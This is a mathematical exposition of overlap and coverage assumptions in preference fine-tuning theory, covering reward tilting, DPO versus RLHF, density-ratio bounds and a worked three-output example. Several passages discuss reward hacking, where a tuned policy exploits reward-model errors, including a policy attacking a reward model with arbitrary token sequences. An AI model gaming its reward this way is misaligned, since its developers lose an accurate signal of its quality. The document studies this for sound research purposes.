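# Overlap assumptions in the theory of preference fine-tuning

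## Reward tilting and why its analysis needs overlap

In preference fine-tuning, developers adjust trained generative models, mainly language models and image generators, to produce outputs people prefer. This normally follows pre-training on a large body of data and supervised training on good examples. The model learns from comparisons between pairs of outputs, made by people or by another model standing in for them. Most of the theory treats preference fine-tuning as reward tilting, in which the new model is the old one with its probabilities reweighted towards higher-scoring outputs. Theorems about how well this works usually assume that the old model already gives enough probability to the outputs the new one will produce. This assumption is called overlap, coverage or concentrability, and it comes in several strengths.

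### From comparisons to a reward

Here x is a prompt and y is an output, which for a language model means a whole response. A policy, π(y | x), is a model seen as a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt. The reference model, π_ref, is the model before preference fine-tuning. Most of the mathematics involves only one prompt at a time, so x can usually be left out.

In the standard pipeline, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out, developers sample two outputs from the reference model for each prompt and ask a person which is better. The result is a preference pair: one preferred output and one rejected output. The analysis then needs a rule linking choices to quality, and nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each output a hidden reward r*(y) and sets

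P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r*(y₁) − r*(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

A reward gap of 1 means people choose the better output about 73% of the time, compared with about 62% at a gap of 0.5. Developers fit a reward model, r̂, by choosing the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable.

Comparisons provide information only about differences in reward. Adding the same constant to every output's reward for a given prompt changes no choice probability, so no amount of comparison data can determine the absolute level of reward. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions that differ by such a constant lead to the same tuned policy, so tuning does not require knowing that level.

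Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains a policy against the learned reward. The policy generates outputs, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the policy to increase

E_π[r̂(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here E_π is the average over outputs drawn from π, and the second term is a penalty for moving away from the reference model, with strength β. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average log ratio of the two probabilities:

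KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E_π[log(π(y)/π_ref(y))].

The divergence used here, KL(π ‖ π_ref), has the tuned policy first and is called the reverse KL, while KL(π_ref ‖ π) is the forward KL. Lu (2026), in *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models*, stresses that the two differ in general and that a KL divergence is infinite when its first argument gives positive probability to something that has zero probability under its second. Estimating the reverse KL requires fresh samples from the policy in training, while samples from the reference model are enough for the forward KL. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) makes use of this difference.

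Without the penalty, the best policy would put all its probability on the highest-scoring output. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and point out that it would happen even with a perfect reward. Rafailov and colleagues also justify the penalty as a way to keep the policy near the outputs on which the reward model is accurate, and this is the reason that matters for overlap.

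### The tilted distribution

The penalised objective has an exact solution. Take any reward r and bring the two terms under one average:

E_π[r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y))] = −β E_π[log( π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)) )].

The expression π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) is never negative, but it does not sum to one. Call its sum Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β), and divide by it to get a proper distribution:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

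Putting π* into the objective gives

objective = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when its two arguments are equal, so π* is the unique maximiser and β log Z is the maximum value. This π* is the tilted distribution. A smaller β makes the exponential steeper and the tilt stronger.

The result is older than language models. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) applies it to an agent's whole sequence of states and notes that the proof is the same as the one behind variational inference, a standard way of approximating a probability distribution. Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence and the tilt as the posterior. On this interpretation, choosing a target distribution and approximating it are separate steps, and a training run can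 go wrong at either.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, runs the formula backwards. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. In the difference between two rewards Z cancels, so the Bradley-Terry probability depends only on the policy and the reference model. DPO replaces π* with a trainable policy π and minimises, over the stored pairs,

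−log σ( β log[π(preferred)/π_ref(preferred)] − β log[π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)] ).

DPO doesn't need a separate reward model or require the policy to generate anything during training, but the policy can drift without limit towards outputs that the stored pairs don't cover.

### A three-output example

Suppose a prompt has three possible outputs, one common, one uncommon and one rare, and that β = 0.2. The density ratio in the last column is an output's probability under the tilt divided by its probability under the reference model.

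| Output | Reference probability | Reward | exp(reward/β) | Tilted probability | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.900 | 0 | 1 | 0.399 | 0.44 |
| Uncommon | 0.099 | 0.5 | 12.2 | 0.535 | 5.4 |
| Rare | 0.001 | 1 | 148.4 | 0.066 | 65.8 |

The normalising constant Z is about 2.25. Tilting raises the expected reward from 0.05 to 0.33, with a reverse KL of 0.85 nats and a forward KL of 0.56 nats. The objective is 0.163, which equals β log Z, as expected. A policy that always gave the rare output would have a reward of 1 but a penalty of 0.2 × log 1,000 = 1.38, so its objective would be −0.38.

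The rare output is the best of the three, but the tilt gives it only about an eighth of the probability of the uncommon one, because the reference model favoured the uncommon output by 99 to 1 and a reward gap of 0.5 shifts those odds by a factor of only 12. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that DPO and RLHF cease to be equivalent on pairs like this, because DPO's derivation assumes an optimal policy that ranks outputs as people do. That looks too strong, since the formula for reward differences holds for any reference model that gives both outputs some probability, and with unlimited Bradley-Terry comparisons among all three outputs DPO would recover exactly the tilt in the table. Their condition does identify pairs that the tilt itself ranks as the reference model does, contrary to the raters, whichever method one uses to reach it. They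 are also right that DPO's loss can fall while the policy still favours the rejected output, as when the odds in favour of that output fall from 99 to 1 to 8 to 1.

### Where the proof changes distributions

So far we have assumed that the true reward r* is known. In practice, developers have an estimate r̂, fitted to a finite number of preference pairs. If the pairs come from π_ref, statistical theory bounds the mean squared error E_ref[(r̂ − r*)²], up to the constant that comparisons cannot determine, and the bound shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of pairs. This bound covers average error on the reference model's outputs, but a guarantee for the tuned model requires r̂ to be accurate on the tuned model's outputs.

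Song and colleagues' proof shows exactly where the two part ways. Let J(π) be the penalised objective under the true reward, Ĵ(π) the same objective under the learned one, and π̂ the policy that maximises Ĵ. For any policy, J(π) = Ĵ(π) + E_π[r* − r̂], because the KL penalties are identical and cancel. Subtracting the value of π̂ from the value of π* gives

J(π*) − J(π̂) = Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂) + E_π*[r* − r̂] + E_π̂[r̂ − r*].

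Since π̂ maximises Ĵ, the difference Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂) is at most zero, so we can drop it from the upper bound. This leaves the reward error averaged over the outputs of π* plus the reward error averaged over the outputs of π̂. The data control only the error averaged over the outputs of π_ref, and neither term is an average of that kind.

To get back to π_ref, the proof rewrites the average. Let w(y) = π(y)/π_ref(y) be the density ratio of a policy π. For any function g,

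E_π[g(y)] = E_ref[w(y) g(y)],

provided π gives no probability to outputs that π_ref rules out. Now take g to be the reward error and apply the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, which bounds the average of a product by the product of the two root mean squares:

|E_π[r̂ − r*]| ≤ √(E_ref[w²]) × √(E_ref[(r̂ − r*)²]).

One factor of w in E_ref[w²] turns the average over π_ref back into an average over π, so E_ref[w²] = E_π[w], the mean density ratio under π itself. This is the average coverage coefficient, C. The change-of-distribution inequality is therefore

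error under π ≤ √(C × mean squared error under π_ref).

Without an assumption on C, the right-hand side may be infinite, which would make the bound vacuous. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove the inequality in this form and describe the coefficient as an amplification factor on the reward model's training error.

Definitions of C and the χ²-divergence vary between papers, which can confuse a reader comparing theorems. Here, C equals one plus the χ²-divergence, E_ref[(w − 1)²]. Tang and colleagues write C for the square root of this quantity. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) defines C as the mean ratio but includes a factor of one half in the χ²-divergence, so its C is one plus twice the divergence.

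The three-output example shows how tight the inequality can be. Suppose the reward model is right on the common and uncommon outputs and wrong by 1 on the rare one. The mean squared error under π_ref is 0.001, and its root is 0.032. The average error under the tilt is 0.066, about twice that root. The tilt's coefficient C is 7.4, so the inequality bounds this error by √(7.4 × 0.001) = 0.086. For the policy that always gives the rare output, C is 1,000, and the error and the bound are both 1.

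Because comparisons identify only differences in reward, complete proofs work with pairs of outputs, and how they form the pairs affects the constant. Huang and colleagues draw one output from π and the other from π_ref. Only one of the two has to change distribution, so the factor on the root mean squared error stays at √C. Song and colleagues draw one output from the optimal policy and one from the returned policy, then bound each density ratio by its largest possible value. This puts the square of the largest ratio under the root, so the factor becomes the largest ratio. For the tilt in the example, the first method gives a factor of 2.7 and the second gives 66.

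### Four measures of overlap

The example yields four numbers, each tied to a different kind of assumption. The most demanding assumption, all-policy coverage, is that the density ratio is bounded over all policies and that the bound is not too large. In the example, this bound is 1,000 because the rare output has a reference probability of 0.001.

The KL of 0.85 nats matters for local coverage, which bounds the density ratio only for policies within a given KL divergence of the reference model. A small KL does not by itself keep the ratio small. Some policies within 0.85 nats of this reference model give the rare output a probability of about 0.195, so their density ratio is about 195, three times that of the tilted policy.

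The remaining two numbers concern only one policy, the tilt. Its largest ratio, about 66, is its worst-case coverage coefficient, C∞. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses such a ratio to define single-policy concentrability and calls the condition much weaker than the all-policy version. Bounding the tilt's average coefficient, 7.4, is a weaker condition still, since a mean cannot exceed a maximum. The average is much smaller than the maximum here because the tilt produces the rare output, where the ratio is 66, only one time in fifteen.

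### Which policy, and which data

Every overlap assumption concerns a particular policy or set of policies, and proofs involve three that are easily confused. The first is the exact tilt, π*, computed from the true reward. The second is the comparator, the policy against which a theorem measures the learner, which may or may not be the tilt. The third is π̂, the policy that training returns, which differs from both whenever the learned reward contains errors.

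In the example, the returned policy can be far from the exact tilt. If the learned reward of the rare output is 2 when the true reward is 1, and the other rewards are correct, exact optimisation returns a policy that produces the rare output 91% of the time. This policy's average coverage coefficient is 833, and its true objective is −0.28, against 0.163 for the exact tilt. If the learned reward is instead 0, an equal error in the other direction, the returned policy hardly ever produces the rare output, and the objective falls by only 0.013. In both cases, the mean squared error under π_ref is 0.001 and the tilt's coefficient is 7.4. A bound on the tilt's ratio therefore cannot guarantee a good result on its own. The theorem must also bound the returned policy's ratio, or the training method must limit how far that policy moves from π_ref, as χ²-regularisation does.

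An error of this size is plausible. Five hundred preference pairs contain a thousand outputs, and there is a 37% chance that a thousand draws from this reference model include no rare output. The comparisons then do not constrain the rare output's reward, and r̂ is whatever value the reward model extrapolates.

Huang and colleagues make use of the freedom to choose a comparator. They judge policies by true reward alone, without the penalty, and prove that their method does nearly as well as any policy the reference model covers well. A policy that always gives the uncommon output has a reward of 0.5 and a coefficient of 10, while one that always gives the rare output has a reward of 1 and a coefficient of 1,000. With a modest dataset the method can hope to match the former even if the latter is out of reach. (They write π* for the comparator; Song and colleagues write it for the maximiser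 of the penalised objective.)

The reference model anchors the KL penalty, and many proofs also assume that it produced the preference data, though another model could have. Song and colleagues give the data distribution its own symbol, μ, before setting μ equal to π_ref for their main theorems, while Huang and colleagues assume from the start that both outputs in a pair come from π_ref. In practice, Tang and colleagues observe, preference data usually come from an earlier policy or a mixture of several. Developers who use a public dataset may have no access to the model that generated it. For that case, Rafailov and colleagues train a stand-in reference model on the preferred outputs, which reduces the mismatch but does not remove it.

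When the two distributions differ, the tilt still depends on π_ref, but the ratio in the change-of-distribution inequality must have μ in its denominator. If the pairs in the example came from a source that produced the three outputs with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the tilt's coefficient relative to the data would be 1.08 instead of 7.4. If the source never produced the rare output, the coefficient would be infinite, even though the tilt would be the same. Prompts can also shift, and Tang and colleagues bound the total amplification by the product of one factor for the change in prompts and another for the change in policy.

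### The same condition in other fields

Causal inference has long faced the same problem. Estimating a treatment's effect on a group requires data in which members of that group had a chance of receiving it, a condition known as positivity or overlap. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, apply this condition to preference data by treating the prompt and the two outputs shown to a rater as the treatment. Positivity then requires every such combination to have a probability strictly between zero and one. They reserve "overlap" for the version that must hold separately for each type of rater. They doubt that text can usefully meet either condition, since any dataset contains a tiny part of the possible prompts and responses, and often only one person has judged a given pair. Generalising to new text then depends on responses sharing features that matter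 to raters.

In *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support*, Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) trace the same idea through reinforcement learning, where it is called concentrability, and computational chemistry, where it is called phase-space overlap. They distinguish three levels of failure. In the first, the target process can reach outcomes that the data process cannot, so the density ratio does not exist. In the second, overlap is thin, and the ratio exists but has no upper limit. In the third, which they call trajectory singularity, the two processes concentrate on different sets of whole sequences, so there is again no ratio. This can happen even when their distributions at each single moment overlap completely. The example has none of these failures, because it has only three outputs, each with positive probability. Even so, a reward error with a root mean square of 0.032 under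 the reference model can become an error of 1 under another policy.

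## Shared support and bounded rewards

The change-of-distribution step divides by π_ref(y), so the reference model must give some probability to every output the other policy can produce. This condition, called absolute continuity or shared support (the support is the set of outputs with positive probability), is the weakest overlap assumption in use. A policy π is absolutely continuous with respect to π_ref if π(y) = 0 whenever π_ref(y) = 0. For continuous outputs such as images, any single output has probability zero, so the condition instead requires that every set with zero probability under π_ref also have zero probability under π.

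### What shared support provides

Under absolute continuity, the density ratio w exists and the change of distribution is valid. The KL divergence is well defined, and it is finite if there are finitely many outputs but can be infinite otherwise. For example, if the outputs are numbered 1, 2, 3, ..., with π(n) = 2^(−n) and π_ref(n) proportional to exp(−2^n), then every output has positive probability under both distributions, but the contribution of output n to the KL approaches 1 as n grows, so the sum is infinite.

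DPO needs a slightly stronger condition, because its implicit reward, β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), is finite only where both probabilities are positive. The exact tilt meets this condition because it multiplies π_ref(y) by a positive, finite number, which makes π(y) positive exactly where π_ref(y) is.

A policy trained with DPO may not have this property. Song and colleagues construct a case with three outputs, of which the reference model produces only the first two. A policy can scale down the tilt's probabilities for those two by the same factor, which leaves their odds unchanged, and put the remaining probability on the third. If the implicit reward has a mean squared error of ε on the first two outputs, the third can receive probability 1 − exp(−√ε/β), which is 15% when ε = 0.001 and β = 0.2. This policy fits the preference data as well as the exact tilt does, but its KL divergence from the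 reference model is infinite, so its true objective is minus infinity.

Standard language models avoid this extreme because their final layer uses a softmax, which exponentiates each token's score and normalises the results into probabilities. The exponential of a finite score is positive, so every token and every sequence of tokens has positive probability, unless numerical rounding makes it zero. Any two such models with the same vocabulary and length limit therefore have the same support.

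Absolute continuity is easy to satisfy and doesn't indicate how much data learning requires. If the rare output in the three-output example had a reference probability of 10^(−12), a policy that always produced it would still be absolutely continuous with respect to the reference policy. Its average coverage coefficient would be 10^12, and it would take a trillion draws from the reference policy on average to see the output once. A theorem in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) covers any comparator that shares the reference policy's support and has a limited KL penalty, but its error bound also contains the comparator's χ²-divergences from the data distribution, summed over steps and divided by the square root of the sample size.

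### Truncated sampling

A token can have positive probability in the model and still never appear in the data, because developers often sample from only part of the model's distribution. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable next tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches p. Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026), in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*, write both as the model's distribution π renormalised over the kept set S: μ(y) = π(y)/π(S) for tokens in S, and 0 otherwise. *Stale but Stable* (2026) points out that the full policy may then not be absolutely continuous with respect to the sampler.

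If the three outputs in the example are tokens and p = 0.95, the sampler keeps the common and uncommon outputs and drops the rare one, which has probability 6.6% under the tilt. The tilt's coefficient relative to data from this sampler therefore rises from 7.4 to infinity. Even if truncation removes only 1% of the probability at each step, 87% of 200-token responses drawn from the full model contain at least one token that the truncated sampler could not have produced.

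Reweighting the samples does not solve the problem. On the kept set, π/μ is just the constant π(S), so the weighted average of g is

E_μ[(π/μ) g] = E_π[g(y) · 1(y ∈ S)],

which omits whatever the dropped tokens would have contributed. Wang and colleagues measured the damage in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Adding a constant to every reward should leave the average update unchanged, but under truncation it pushes the policy towards the sampler or away from it, and so changes the policy's entropy, or randomness. In a model with 2 billion parameters, token-level reweighting left 98% of this drift in place.

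Renormalising the learner's probabilities over the kept tokens removes the drift. In a 9-billion-parameter model, this raised accuracy on held-out problems by 8.8 points after ten training steps, compared with no correction. Renormalising restores shared support by truncating the learner's policy to the same tokens, so the data still contain nothing about the dropped ones. This matters if developers later sample from the full model. The experiments in *Stale but Stable* avoid the issue by turning truncation off. Sampling at a low temperature, which favours probable tokens without excluding any, also distorts the data, but exact reweighting corrects this.

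### How bounded rewards limit the density ratio

A second common assumption puts a number on the overlap. Song and colleagues assume that the true reward never exceeds some limit in absolute value, while *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) takes it to lie between zero and a maximum. The tilt depends only on the range, R = r_max − r_min, for a given prompt. Since Z is the average of exp(r/β) under π_ref, it is at least exp(r_min/β). Therefore

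w(y) = exp(r(y)/β)/Z ≤ exp((r_max − r_min)/β) = exp(R/β).

The bound does not depend on the length of the output, because the reward applies to the whole response. In the three-output example, R = 1 and β = 0.2, so the bound is e^5, or about 148, while the actual maximum is 66. The maximum would equal the bound only if Z were at its minimum of 1, but the uncommon output alone contributes 1.2 to Z.

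With R = 10 and β = 0.05, the bound is e^200, or about 10^87. Guaranteeing an average error of 0.1 under the tilt with the change-of-distribution inequality would then require a mean squared error of about 10^(−89) under π_ref, which is unachievable with any dataset. The bound goes to infinity as β approaches zero, and some developers keep β close to zero. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that a weak KL penalty, or none at all, can improve results in domains such as mathematics.

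The actual ratio may be far smaller than the bound. If the outputs with the highest reward have a combined reference probability of 1%, then Z is at least 0.01 × exp(r_max/β), and no density ratio exceeds 100 however small β is. The bound is close to the actual maximum ratio only when the best outputs are extremely rare and most of the others have rewards near the minimum.

The same exponential applies to errors in the reward. *GARDO* (2025), which concerns image models, states that the tilt multiplies the reference odds between two images by exp(reward difference/β). At β = 0.05, an error of 0.5 in the reward difference changes the odds by a factor of about 22,000.

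The bound holds for the exact maximiser of a penalised objective, where R is the range of the reward in that objective. When the learned reward of the rare output is 2, exact optimisation gives a ratio of 913, against a bound of e^10, or about 22,000. Training that stops short of the maximum can produce a policy that exceeds the bound. For example, a policy that gives the rare output 25% of the time, and keeps the odds between the other two, has a true objective of 0.054, higher than the reference model's 0.051, but its density ratio is 250, above the bound of 148. The corresponding limit on the KL, R/β, is more robust. It holds for any policy whose penalised objective is at least as high as the reference model's, because the policy's reward can have risen by no more than R. Song and colleagues prove this limit for the exact RLHF policy.

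### When rewards are bounded

A bound on the true reward amounts to an assumption about raters. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward range of 10 means that raters prefer the worst output to the best about once in 22,000 comparisons. If they never did, the reward gap would be infinite.

Developers can bound a learned reward, and Song and colleagues describe clipping and normalisation as standard in RLHF. DPO's implicit reward is unbounded, since it goes to minus infinity as π(y) goes to zero. Rescaling is just another way to change β, because dividing every reward by 10 has the same effect on the tilt as multiplying β by 10. Clipping does change the target. Clipping rewards at 0.5 reduces the largest ratio in the example from 66 to 5.8, but it also reduces the probability of the best output under the tilt from 6.6% to 0.6% and the expected true reward from 0.33 to 0.29. Kwa, Thomas and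 Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no reason to take account of huge gains or losses if developers clipped its reward.

Bounding the reward does not reliably prevent reward hacking, in which a policy exploits flaws in the reward model. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared several methods on a 2-billion-parameter model. They argue for bounded rewards, but when they clipped rewards to within one standard deviation of the running mean, the tuned model won 0% of length-adjusted comparisons with the model it started from, compared with 0.1% for unshaped rewards. Rescaling by the running minimum and maximum gave 67%, and applying a sigmoid to the reward's margin over a reference response gave 71%. Both methods confine the reward to between 0 and 1, while the clipping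 window moves with the running mean. Even a range of 1 permits a density ratio of e^100 at β = 0.01, one of the penalty strengths Fu and colleagues tried.

### Heavy-tailed reward errors

Kwa and colleagues study rewards with no effective bound. They call a reward heavy-tailed if, for outputs of the reference model, the probability that it exceeds t falls more slowly than any exponential in t. For such a reward, E_ref[exp(r/β)] is infinite for every β, so Z is infinite and the tilt does not exist. They also prove that, for any heavy-tailed reward with a finite mean, a policy can have an arbitrarily high mean reward while its KL is arbitrarily close to zero.

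The construction chooses a high reward threshold t, raises the probability of exceeding it to c/t for a constant c, and scales down the probability of all other responses. Suppose the reward under the reference model exceeds t with probability 1/t³, for t of at least 1, and let c = 10. At t = 1,000, the new policy exceeds the threshold 1% of the time, which raises the mean reward from 1.5 to about 16.5 at a KL of 0.15. Raising t to 1,000,000 leaves the mean reward about the same and reduces the KL to 0.0003, but the average coverage coefficient grows from about 100,000 to 100 million. If the extreme rewards are errors, true quality hardly changes, since the policy behaves like the reference model nearly all the time. The construction fails when rewards are bounded within a range of width R, because moving 1% of the probability can add at most R/100 to the mean.

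A language model with a length limit has finitely many outputs, so its rewards are bounded. Kwa and colleagues therefore ask whether a heavy-tailed distribution describes the rewards well over the range they take. It did not for one open reward model, whose rewards for 16,000 responses from a chat model were approximately normal. They also searched for token sequences with extreme rewards. Producing the best one 1% of the time would have required about 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the mean reward by less than 0.03.

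Light-tailed errors are reassuring only if they are also independent of true quality. Kwa and colleagues prove that the tilt's true quality then grows without limit as β falls, provided quality itself has no upper limit. They doubt that errors are independent in practice, and suggest that dependence explains why heavy optimisation against light-tailed reward models still lowers quality. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) likewise finds the worst outcomes when the tail of the error depends on the true goal.

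In a later reply, *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) replace the KL with a Rényi divergence, from a family that puts more weight on large density ratios. The Rényi divergence of order 2 equals log C, so limiting it limits the average coverage coefficient. They prove that a fixed limit on the divergence caps the rise in mean reward for a broad class of heavy tails. Their class excludes the 1/t³ example, but that example has finite variance, so the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives a similar cap. If C is at most 10, the mean reward can rise by no more than 2.6. The cap limits genuine improvements as much as errors.

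Zhang and colleagues tested the idea by raising a learned reward to powers of up to 10, which makes its tails heavy. Under a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed, but under Rényi penalties it rose and levelled off. They saw the same contrast when a policy attacked a reward model with arbitrary token sequences, which produced extreme rewards without any transformation. This does not contradict Kwa and colleagues' measurements, because the extreme rewards came from policies in training, while Kwa and colleagues' theorem concerns rewards under the reference model. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) still assumes light-tailed noise and leaves heavy-tailed errors to future work.

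### Three levels of failure

Chen and colleagues distinguish three levels of failure, which differ in what can still be learned from data. Truncated sampling is an example of the first level, no coverage. If a fixed policy has the tilt's probabilities and the rare output's reward could be anything from 0 to 1, samples that never include this output show only that the policy's expected reward lies between 0.27 and 0.33. More such samples will not narrow the interval. Chen and colleagues warn against treating this as a high-variance problem. Capping large weights stabilizes an estimate but does not supply the missing information.

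Even light-tailed rewards can cause the second level, thin overlap, in which the ratio has no upper limit. For example, if the reward under the reference model exceeds t with probability e^(−t), the tilt exists only for β above 1, and its largest ratio is infinite. Its average coefficient is finite when β > 2 (1.125 at β = 4) and infinite when 1 < β ≤ 2. Estimation is still possible when the average coefficient is infinite, but Chen and colleagues report that it converges more slowly. A softmax model with a length limit always has a largest ratio, so it formally falls outside this level even if that ratio is 10^87.

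The third level, mutual singularity, requires a set with probability one under the target and zero under the data distribution. It arises mainly for the sampling paths of diffusion models. Chen and colleagues argue that a single step the data process never takes makes two distributions over whole sequences mutually singular. Their proof shows only that the target can produce a set of sequences that the data process cannot, which is the first level. Truncated sampling is a counterexample to their claim. When truncation removes 1% of the probability at each step, 13% of the full model's 200-token responses consist entirely of tokens that the sampler keeps, so the two distributions still overlap.

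## Coverage of all policies and of policies near the reference model

Training can return a policy far from the exact tilt, so a bound on the tilt's density ratio does not guarantee a bound for the learned policy. The simplest remedy is to assume that no policy has a large ratio. Song and colleagues conclude that DPO needs this assumption, while a weaker one about policies close to the reference model is enough for RLHF.

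### Bounding the ratio for every policy

All-policy coverage, which Song and colleagues call global coverage, holds with constant C_all if

π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ≤ C_all

for every policy π, every prompt x that can occur and every output y, counting 0/0 as 0. It is enough, they point out, for every output to have a reference probability of at least 1/C_all. If "every policy" means every possible distribution over outputs, this is also necessary. One such policy always gives the least likely output, and its density ratio is one over that output's reference probability. The smallest valid constant is therefore 1/min π_ref(y), which is 1,000 in the three-output example.

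A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can write 50,000^100, or about 10^470, different responses of 100 tokens. Their probabilities sum to at most one, so at least one response has probability at most about 10^(−470), and C_all is at least about 10^470. Only a model that chose tokens uniformly at random would reach this lower bound. If the least likely token at each step has probability 10^(−8), the constant is at least 10^800.

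The constant is smaller if the theorem covers fewer policies. Song and colleagues' proofs change distribution only for π* and the policy that training returns, so any class certain to contain both is enough. Choosing a network architecture hardly narrows the class, because a large enough softmax model can put almost all its probability on a single response. Restricting the class to tilts of the reference model by bounded rewards narrows it greatly, because the exp(R/β) bound then applies however rare the rarest output is. Classes in which outputs share features can also help, because a policy then cannot change one output's probability independently of the others.

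### What DPO needs

Song and colleagues prove that all-policy coverage is sufficient for DPO. Their decomposition of the loss, J(π*) − J(π̂), applies to a policy that exactly maximises the penalised objective under some learned reward. Any policy with the same support as π_ref is the exact maximiser under its own implicit reward, so the decomposition applies to DPO, and changing distribution gives

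J(π*) − J(π_DPO) ≤ O(C_all √ε),

where ε is the mean squared error of the implicit reward under π_ref and O(·) hides a fixed numerical factor.

With C_all at 10^470, guaranteeing a loss below 0.1 would require an ε of about 10^(−942). We can get a much better bound without any learning theory. No policy's KL divergence from the reference model can exceed log C_all, so if rewards span a range R, no policy can lose more than R + β log C_all. With R = 1 and β = 0.2, this is about 217. That is very large for rewards that span a range of only 1, but the theorem's bound is hundreds of orders of magnitude larger unless ε is almost zero.

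For the converse, Song and colleagues use the three-output counterexample from the previous section, in which the reference model never produces the third output and a DPO policy gives it 15% of the probability. The example requires the implicit reward to be accurate in absolute terms on the two covered outputs, a stricter condition than DPO's loss imposes. That loss depends only on the odds between those two outputs, so a policy could give the third output 99% and fit the preference data equally well. Song and colleagues also prove a similar result for identity preference optimisation (IPO), a relative of DPO with a squared loss. Even minimising IPO's loss exactly on unlimited data fixes only the ratio between the two covered outputs' probabilities, not their total.

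In both examples the KL divergence is infinite because the third output has a reference probability of exactly zero. A softmax language model gives every output a positive probability. If the third output's reference probability is 10^(−470) instead, a policy that gives it 15% has a KL divergence of about 162 nats and a penalty of about 32 at β = 0.2. For a policy that gives it 99%, the KL divergence is about 1,070 nats and the penalty is 214. The data would still never include the third output, so the DPO loss would not rule out either policy.

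The counterexample therefore proves that DPO needs full support, which language models have. With full support, the loss in the counterexample grows with the logarithm of C_all, while the sufficiency theorem's bound grows with C_all itself. Song and colleagues call all-policy coverage "necessary and sufficient", which is correct about whether C_all must be finite but does not establish how large a finite C_all DPO can tolerate.

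### Policies within a KL ball

Local coverage limits the ratio π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) only for policies near the reference model. It holds with constant C_loc(ρ) if the ratio is at most C_loc(ρ) for every policy π whose KL divergence from π_ref, averaged over prompts, is at most ρ nats. Since these are only some of the policies, C_loc(ρ) never exceeds C_all.

To use this condition, a proof must first show that the returned policy lies inside the ball. Song and colleagues assume that the learned reward always lies between −R′ and R′, a range of 2R′. Since the KL of an exact tilt is at most its reward range divided by β, the exact RLHF policy lies within a radius of 2R′/β. The same limit puts π* in the ball, provided the true reward obeys the same limits. With both policies inside, the rest of the proof goes through as before:

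J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ O(C_loc(2R′/β) √ε).

Here ε is the mean squared error of r̂ under π_ref. When the reference model gives some outputs zero probability, C_all is infinite but C_loc can be finite, because any policy that produces those outputs has infinite KL divergence from π_ref and falls outside the ball. Song and colleagues' separation between DPO and RLHF is sharpest in this case.

They concede that RLHF would fail on the same counterexample if the learned reward of the third output went to infinity. They consider this unrealistic because developers bound learned rewards, whereas DPO's implicit reward has no bound. So the separation depends on which rewards each method can represent as well as on where its samples come from. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025), which shares three authors with the earlier paper, proves that RLHF and DPO have the same optima,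 whatever the coverage, if optimisation is exact and the reward model can represent exactly the rewards implicit in the policies. A reward model that flexible could give an unseen output an extreme reward, and RLHF would then fail in the same way as DPO.

### How much the KL ball excludes

Song and colleagues recognise that the density ratio can be very large even when the KL is bounded, as large as exp(ρ/π(y)) for an output y, and they assume that the local constant is "reasonably small". The following calculation, which is not in their paper, applies their definition literally to all policies in the ball.

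Take R′ = 1 and β = 0.2, so that the radius is 10 nats, and an output y with a reference probability of 10^(−470). Let a policy give y a probability q and scale down everything else in proportion. Its KL is

q log(q/10^(−470)) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − 10^(−470))).

The logarithm of 10^470 is about 1,082, so for small q the KL is a little under 1,082q. Moving about 0.9% of the probability onto y therefore gives a KL of about 10 nats. The density ratio is then 0.009 × 10^470, or about 10^468, so the local constant is only about a hundred times smaller than the all-policy one. Shrinking the radius hardly helps, because bringing the constant down to a million would require a radius of about 10^(−463) nats, which is too small for any useful training.

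KL averages the log ratio over the policy's own outputs, so an output that the policy produces once in a hundred responses contributes only a hundredth of its log ratio to the KL, but the coverage constant depends on the full ratio.

Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, explain why the theorem still holds. Exact RLHF can return only tilts of the reference model by a reward from the reward model's class, and π* is also such a tilt, so the other policies in the ball don't affect the theorem. With rewards between −1 and 1 and β = 0.2, a tilt gives any response at most e^10 (about 22,000) times its probability under the reference model, whatever the response's length.

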